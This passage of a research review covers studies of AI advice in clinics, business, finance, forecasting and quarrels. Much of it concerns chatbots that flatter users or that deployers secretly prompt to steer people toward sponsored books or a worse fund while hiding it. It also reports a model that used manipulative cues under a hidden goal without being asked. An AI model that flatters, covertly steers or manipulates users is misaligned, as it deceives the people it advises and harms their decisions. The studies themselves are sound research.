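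The officers' recorded decisions did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment rarely failed, so even a perfect tool could have lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 17 in the control group and 14 in the AI group. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

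Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool.

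The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult shortly before the trial. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests that they were learning from it.

Rare cases barely affect the average rate of treatment failure over 14 days. In a Michigan Public (2026) story, Njeri, one of the clinical officers, describes an infant she would have sent home on any other day. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks, but it could have affected the child for life. A single story can't show how often this happens, or how often an alert distracts an officer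 from something else. But the tool cost only about four cents per patient in the trial, so rare successes could justify it, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

### Running a business

Business advice is harder to score, because there is usually no expert panel that knows the right answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, used revenues and profits instead. In its five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, a randomly chosen group got access to a business assistant based on GPT-4.

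On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But entrepreneurs who were doing well before the experiment did just over 15% better with it, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of 3 or 4%, which could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

The researchers found that the gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out, not from the quality of their questions or the answers they received. Suppose the assistant gives two shopkeepers the same list of suggestions, including a price cut and a new product that nearby shops don't sell. One knows that her customers come for convenience and would keep paying her current prices, so she orders the product. The other cuts his prices and loses money on every sale.

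In the Oxford trial, the loss came from users leaving out facts that the model needed. Here, both groups received equally good advice, and its value depended on the recipient's judgement. This finding rests on splitting the participants into subgroups, which is weaker evidence than an overall effect. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one might make fewer poor suggestions, but it would still have less information about a particular shop than the person who runs it.

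The way people ask for financial advice does seem to matter. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research by Taha Choukhmane of MIT and his colleagues, who had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. They gave these to recent models from OpenAI and Google, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice throughout their lives. The advice was mostly sound. The models encouraged people to save, diversify and take less risk after 45, but recommended spending cuts that were too sharp for people who lost their jobs.

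The researchers wrote detailed requests that included age, income, savings and assumptions about the economy, and these produced better advice than the participants' own requests. One typical participant asked only where to invest $50 at first and $25 a month after that. In the simulation, people who had never used AI for financial questions received advice that left them with almost $100,000 (about 6%) less at age 60 than experienced users.

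Women's requests led to about 4% less wealth than men's. Around two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers kept the request the same and labelled it as coming from a woman. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice exactly for decades, so it measures the quality of the advice but not how people would act on it.

### Forecasting

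Forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened, and no one can look up the answer beforehand. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One group's assistant followed the methods of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Another group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. A control group used an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

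Both assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question had a large effect on the results, and without it the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Even the bad one may have supplied useful facts or made people think for longer. Since the control group also had an AI, the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would help someone who would otherwise forecast alone.

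Machines have since caught up with professional forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison by Metaculus, between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

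An amateur who copied the best bots would therefore probably forecast about as well as a professional. A professional who makes different mistakes from the bots could do even better by averaging their own forecast with the bots', but the contests only compared people with bots, so they don't show how much better.

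## Advice that agrees with the user

Some advice changes with what the user hopes to hear. Suppose a clinic offers two nurses the same job. One tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards accepting, and the other says she is leaning towards staying in her current job. A sycophantic chatbot dwells on the clinic's better pay with the nurse who wants to leave, and on the friendly ward with the nurse who wants to stay. Everything it tells them may be true, but they get opposite advice.

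### How training rewards agreement

Training on ratings can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally sound replies and choose the one that sides with the user 55 times out of 100. Training makes the model more likely to write whichever kind of reply scores higher on average, so unless something limits this effect, the model would side with the user almost every time rather than 55% of the time. Developers can counteract this by grading replies against written principles, as Anthropic did for relationship advice.

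People seem to rate AI advice more highly when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated replies that sided with them 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done. The researchers think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agrees in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), calling sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Neither Meng nor Cheng's group compared models trained with and without user approval, so they are inferring the cause from what users prefer.

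Many researchers fear that sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. For example, a nurse who half wants to leave her job might hear five reasons to go, become certain, and stop looking for reasons to stay. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, with 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule. Psychologists have used such tasks since 1960 to show that people look for evidence that fits their first guess. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the new experiment suggests that using AI can strengthen this habit.

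### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann designed their experiment to test whether sycophantic advice has this effect on decisions in general. They took their 30 tasks from an earlier project by other researchers, so they could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. Each participant did ten of the tasks.

Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. In the dictator game, for example, they had $3 and could lean towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

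- no chat, so that they went straight to their final decision
- a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, built on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2
- the same chat with a more sycophantic chatbot, whose system prompt also told it to help users feel confident in their leaning

The chat opened with a ready-made message, which participants could edit, telling the chatbot about the task and their leaning.

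The main measure was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and the others send $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If chatting changes the averages to $2.30 and $0.30, the gap grows to $2.00 and choices have diverged, which is the feared outcome. If it changes them to $1.80 and $0.70, the gap shrinks to $1.10 and choices have converged.

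To check whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, the researchers listed 201 arguments for the options and had another language model record which ones came up in about 10,000 conversations. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that supported the user's leaning than arguments that opposed it. Human assistants who checked a sample agreed with the language model's records 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

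The results below are in standard deviations (SD), except for the share of arguments. All the changes are relative to having no chat.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people leaning towards the higher option | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices of people leaning towards the lower option | +0.10 | +0.02 |
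| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gain in accuracy where there was a correct answer | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the method |
| Gain in confidence where there was no correct answer | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The ordinary chatbot brought opposing groups closer together, even though it favoured whichever side the user was on. Chatting closed about a fifth of the gap between them, which was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat. Choices moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, about how much people would pay for coffee, had a marginally significant change in the other direction.

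Few experts expected this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices apart. They had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have led them to give it too much weight.

The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of the convergence, but it did not leave people's choices significantly further apart than no chat at all. It had a clearer effect on their confidence. People leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were that their own side was right. A flattered user may make the same choice as before but be less willing to reconsider it later.

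Some of the convergence may come from the way the experiment measured choices. If chatting made people choose more randomly, the averages of the two groups would move closer, especially in yes-or-no decisions, where anyone who changes their mind has to switch sides. When the researchers used how sure people were instead of what they chose in the three yes-or-no tasks, the convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations. That is still clearly different from zero, and choosing more randomly would not have made people more accurate.

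Convergence also doesn't necessarily improve decisions, since two nurses who lean toward opposite choices may both be right. The evidence that decisions improved comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer.

### Whether people allow for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and adjust for it. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot to score the clinic's offer out of 10, and it always adds two points for users who want to accept. A neutral score would be 5, so it tells her 7. If she knows about the habit, she subtracts two and gets back to 5. In general, if the neutral score is *s*, the flattery is *b*, and the user subtracts the flattery she expects, *e*, she is left with

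*s* + (*b* − *e*).

Flattery misleads her only if she doesn't expect it. The chatbot's answer is still useful because it depends on *s*, so a bad offer would have scored lower. This could explain why an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together while an unusually sycophantic one did not.

If the account is right, people who seldom use AI should expect less flattery than they get, so their choices should converge less. With the ordinary chatbot, their choices converged by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 among people who use AI at least weekly, a statistically significant difference.

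But regular users may instead give a chatbot's information more weight. They chose to use AI often, and they rated the experiment's chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than infrequent users did. If infrequent users converged less because they underestimate flattery, the gap between the groups should be about as large with the more sycophantic chatbot, since the difference in *e* is the same. But with that chatbot, choices converged by about 0.03 in both groups. Although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the discounting explanation, they fit better with regular users giving more weight to a chatbot's information when it provides some.

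There is better evidence that people get some information from the advice. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, but not when the conversation was longer or the chatbot asked more questions. These are correlations, but they suggest that the content of the advice mattered more than the extra time to think.

### Advice about quarrels

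Cheng and colleagues found a much more worrying result when they studied conflicts between people. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Another language model sorted the replies, and the endorsement rate was the share of approvals among replies that explicitly gave or withheld approval. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was okay to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

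On about 3,000 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. Averaging the two differences gives the widely quoted figure that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, which is a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The models also endorsed 47% of more than 6,500 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

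The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels from the forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either sided with them or didn't. All participants then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

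| | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.5 and 2.0 points higher | 1.0 point higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 1.0 and 1.5 points lower | 0.5 points lower |

The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had a settled view from living through them. In the written messages, half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

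Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more, rating its competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They did not seem to notice that it was taking their side. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective. One reason may be that models often express approval in neutral, academic language. When a user admitted that he had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

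These findings suggest that people don't adjust for flattery. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but its approval influenced them about as much as when they thought a person had. If they had expected more flattery from an AI than from a stranger and adjusted for it, the AI's approval should have influenced them less. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, believes that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

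### The dispute over the comparisons

Cheng's comparison between models and people has a weakness. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, an early version of the *Science* article, the human replies to the general questions came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Maier and colleagues object that arguing is normal on Reddit, so the replies may be harsher than most human advice. Meng, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), makes a similar point and adds that people probably flatter each other too.

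In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider. They defend comparing AI with strangers who have no stake in the quarrel, since many users see AI as neutral. They also report that the result held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead of Reddit's. They leave open whether friends and family would have agreed with users more or less often than strangers did.

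Maier and colleagues' own donation experiment supports Cheng on this point. The chatbot affirmed what participants wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so AI does seem to side with users more than strangers do.

Conlon and Schwardmann raise a more serious objection. Cheng's experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no group without a chatbot. Participants who discussed a real quarrel rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 after the chatbot approved and 4.2 after it disapproved. Without a chatbot, they might have answered 4.2, which would mean the approving chatbot caused the whole difference, or 5.2, which would mean the disapproving chatbot caused it by making them humbler. The approving chatbot also endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, so the disapproving one was unusual.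 The experiment is therefore good evidence that making chatbots more critical would change how people see their quarrels, but it can't show whether talking to today's chatbots makes people behave worse than talking to nobody.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot either, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A later team that included some of the same researchers did use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng's experiments came from the comparison chatbot's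 disapproval. The evidence is indirect because the later experiment measured different outcomes. Also, if people took the neutral replies as approval, the comparison would hide some of the effect of sycophancy.

### Why both results can hold

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies make the same comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left opposing groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. Conlon and Schwardmann would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart if they had compared only the two chatbots, as Cheng did. But even the more sycophantic chatbot did not leave choices significantly further apart than they were in the group without a chat. A chatbot can help people overall but help them less than a franker one would. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a similar pattern in a 2025 study of political attitudes by Rathje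 and colleagues, in which standard models had no effect but models with stronger instructions to agree or disagree sometimes did.

The decisions also differed. In most of the 30 tasks, the chatbot could supply a missing fact or a forgotten argument, and it had roughly as much information about the task as the user did. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account. If the nurse writes that her sister ruined her birthday, the chatbot can't tell what the sister would say, and there is no correct answer that would bring the two of them to agree.

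Conlon and Schwardmann's data offer weak evidence that this matters. In tasks that involved moral or social trade-offs, choices converged by 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.16 in the other tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, so a larger experiment on moral decisions is needed to establish whether they are an exception. None of the tasks involved a quarrel with someone the participant knew.

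Unlike the previous two experiments, a study by Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated chatbot use, with 1,364 people over three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. Flattery may therefore make people more likely to follow advice without making the advice any better. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others.

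These participants didn't tire of the flattery over three weeks. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. If people gradually replace friends who would disagree with them with a chatbot that doesn't, the harm could build up over time, and an experiment on single decisions would miss it. However, the researchers found no detectable difference in intellectual humility between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

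### Whether users and markets reward it

If users prefer flattery, companies have a commercial reason to supply it, even if it leads to worse decisions. Cheng and colleagues expect this and call for regulation, including tests for sycophancy before a model's release. Conlon and Schwardmann found less reason to worry. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. Their preference for the newer GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was stronger.

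The two groups of researchers offered people different choices. Cheng's participants preferred approval to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's did not want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already provides. Both findings would be true if people like a moderate amount of flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one when asked which they most wanted to keep using. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

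Companies don't seem to be making their models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness had shown no significant trend since 2024. The messages were about topics such as savings and lotteries, so a model that is fairly balanced on these could still take the user's side in a quarrel.

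## Advice from a model with a hidden goal

A sycophantic chatbot slants its advice towards what the user wants. A chatbot can also slant its advice towards its deployer's goals. Users are less likely to notice this, because they usually don't know what those goals are.

Suppose the nurse's bank offers a chatbot that helps customers choose a pension fund. The bank earns more from one of the funds, so it adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to present that fund as the more suitable choice whenever a customer seems unsure. This changes the advice all those customers get without the bank having to retrain the model or persuade any staff, and the bank can remove the sentence the next morning.

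### Why users may not notice

The nurse sees the reply but not the prompt. She has only one conversation, so she can't compare the reply with what the chatbot would have written without the extra sentence. Every statement in the reply may be true, since most products have some real advantage that a chatbot can stress.

Most of the prompt that Greubel and colleagues wrote for their index-fund experiment would also suit an honest adviser. They told the chatbot to be friendly, to avoid jargon and to answer in no more than three short sentences. But they also told it to "subtly steer" undecided people towards one fund and never to mention that it was committed to one.

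*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice steering. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

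| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

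A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most participants were in this group. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, so a deployer who wants to avoid detection gives up some influence. With the secretive chatbot, about twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as would have by chance.

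The experiment measures influence rather than harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Participants who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking $1. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

### Steering people to the worse fund

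The index-fund experiment can measure harm because one of its two funds was always the worse choice. Greubel and colleagues, economists at the University of Bayreuth, based their results on 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then saw the two funds, which tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

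If someone invests *x* units per period, their final holding is the same market growth multiplied by

(*x* − 2) × 0.91 in one fund, or (*x* − 6) × 0.97 in the other.

Whatever the market does, the fund with cheaper purchases is better when *x* is below about 66.7, and the other fund is better above that. An investor who puts in all 100 units gets 89.18 times the growth from the first fund and 91.18 times from the second. The correct choice therefore doesn't depend on the investor's taste for risk, but few people will see it at a glance.

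The chatbot was built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked it neutrally, it picked the better fund 99% of the time. In the experiment, they prompted it to promote a randomly chosen fund.

| Adviser | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
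| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any adviser, 63.7% chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore prevent many mistakes or cause even more, depending on its instructions. If half of all banks promoted the better fund and half the worse one, the neutral chatbot's two results would average 60.8%, slightly below the result without an adviser.

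Investors could send up to ten messages but most often sent only one. Many therefore changed their decisions after reading a single reply of about three sentences.

The chatbot also misled people who tended to choose well without help. Among investors who had put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. This group scored higher on financial literacy, although some may have been right by luck, because the common rule of picking the fund with the lower management fee gave them the correct answer.

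By the definition used here, this is very strong influence but not quite control. Changing the fund named in the neutral chatbot's prompt changed the choices of at least 53% of people, and the chatbot could steer people to a fund even when it would earn them less. But about a third still chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

The human advisers had less influence, although they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The gap between the chatbot and the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and mostly made the same kinds of argument. Another language model rated the chatbot's arguments as more persuasive, which is consistent with the results but doesn't explain why the chatbot had more influence.

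One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers ran the different versions on different days instead of randomly assigning people to them, so the groups with and without a chatbot may have differed a little. Adjusting for age, education and similar factors barely changed the results. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between promoting one fund and promoting the other, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a promoted fund within each version.

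The stakes were also tiny, since choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, based on the fees and odds the researchers set. Someone choosing a real pension would have far more reason to check the sums, though real fees are harder to compare.

### Whether it helps to disclose the interest

Telling investors that the adviser had an interest made no detectable difference, as the table shows. In the bank version, Greubel and colleagues told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. They had expected this to make investors more sceptical.

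That notice left out how large the bonus was and which fund would trigger it. Investors would have had to infer for themselves that the chatbot was recommending the fund that paid the bank.

The labels in the e-book experiment were much more specific, since they marked the exact books the chatbot was promoting. Even so, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points. Given the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat. But Salvi and colleagues found that people who saw labels still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people whose chatbot merely listed those books first.

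One reason may be that a disclosure gives people grounds to trust the adviser less but doesn't help them work out what to do instead. An investor who can't compare the fees, for example, still has no better answer. Another reason, Salvi and colleagues suggest, may be that people see a "Sponsored" label without concluding that the chatbot's description of the book is biased.

Customer satisfaction scores would be only a weak sign to a bank that its chatbot was promoting a worse fund. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

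The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. EU rules on investment services go beyond disclosure. Firms that give advice must act in the client's best interests, and they may not pay staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product. They also propose that firms screen out any product that is worse than an equivalent one in every outcome, unless they can document why it suits a particular client. This screening would have caught the bad advice in their experiment, but few real products are so clearly inferior.

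### Different models, different risks

A deployer can also change people's decisions without any hidden instruction, by choosing which model to use. In the South Korean pension experiment, Choi and colleagues gave the same request and information to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, without telling either to favour anything. GPT-4 Turbo put 30% of the money into one very risky product, while GPT-4o put in 5%. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had an expected return 3.1 percentage points a year higher than GPT-4o's, and its volatility was 6.3 points higher.

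The typical person who revised their portfolio adopted about half of the recommended change, so a good part of this difference reached people's final choices. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with an expected return 1.2 points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher than those who saw the conservative one, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. An employer who picked one of these models to advise its staff would have changed how much risk the staff took with their retirement savings, probably without knowing it.

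Neither portfolio was wrong, so nobody would have had reason to complain. A company that wanted its customers in riskier products could choose a model that tends to recommend them, and an auditor who read the system prompt would find no sign of this. The advice was also not very stable. When the researchers repeated the request 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave the portfolio they had used for it 32 times, and GPT-4o gave the one they had used for it 16 times.

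People were poor judges of whether they needed the advice. Afterwards, 27% believed that their original portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved less towards the recommendation, although some may have formed the belief later to justify ignoring the advice.

### Whether manipulation makes a covert goal more effective

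The Bayreuth chatbot had a covert goal but no instructions about which tactics to use. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether telling a model to manipulate people makes it more effective. Each of the 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

About a third of the participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. For the remaining third, the prompt also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

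The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who started neutral or leaning towards the promoted side moved at least halfway from their starting point to that end of the 0-to-100 belief scale. They counted it as flipped if a person who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants could then put a small bonus towards a donation to a campaign group, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The odds ratios below compare each chatbot with the cards, so 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

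| Subject | Instructions | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Covert goal only | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Public policy | Goal and cues | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | Covert goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Finance | Goal and cues | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
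| Health | Covert goal only | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |
| Health | Goal and cues | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The chatbots changed people's beliefs more than what they did with money. The largest odds ratio, 4.76, corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49% of people. In the same domain, 62% of those whose chatbot had a goal and cues invested their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Participants invested in the mix of funds they had chosen, so part of the 10-point difference may reflect confidence in their own plan rather than following the chatbot.

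In health, the chatbot with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, partly because the health cards worked so well. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The chatbot with a goal and cues strengthened the beliefs of 59% of users in health and 49% in finance, so the chatbot itself was no weaker on health. The researchers note that the health cards looked like reviews from other users, which people may find especially convincing. Participants also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive, possibly because the model's safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

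A hidden goal can lead a model to manipulate users even if nobody asks it to. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. These figures cover only the policy conversations, and they are rough because another language model judged the replies. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. In a separate test with simulated users, cues appeared in 22.3% of replies when the model had a hidden goal and in 1.9% when it was told simply to help the user decide.

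Using more cues did not consistently bring more success. In the policy conversations, the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, although one used cues more than three times as often. The extra instructions did affect some beliefs about funds and supplements. People's beliefs and behaviour changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and their beliefs changed more when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

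A regulator who looked only for manipulative language would thus miss much of the influence, and participants might miss it too. In finance, they rated their agreement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves at 3.8 out of 5 on average, whether or not the prompt called for manipulation.

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented, the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most, and each person took part in a single session. In the policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window to check what they had read. Outside the experiments, a saver could look up the fund, ask a friend or wait before deciding, which would probably weaken the effect. But a bank could also use what it knows about her finances and talk to her for years, so these experiments may understate what a determined deployer could achieve.

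### Advice that encourages dishonesty

Steered advice can also harm people other than the user. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI advice can make people lie for money. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them £0.50 per point reported, so a six earned £3. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so the further the average rises above that, the more the group lied.

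The advice came from other people or from GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers trained further on what those people had written. Some of the human advisers would earn £3 if the reader reported a six but were not allowed to mention this.

| Advice (source not revealed) | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Dishonest, written by AI | 4.59 | 32% |
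| Dishonest, written by a person | 4.58 | 39% |

People lied a little without advice and considerably more after reading advice that encouraged lying. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. One explanation is that people already know the case for honesty, while advice to lie gives them an excuse. Participants who read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who read advice to be honest (28).

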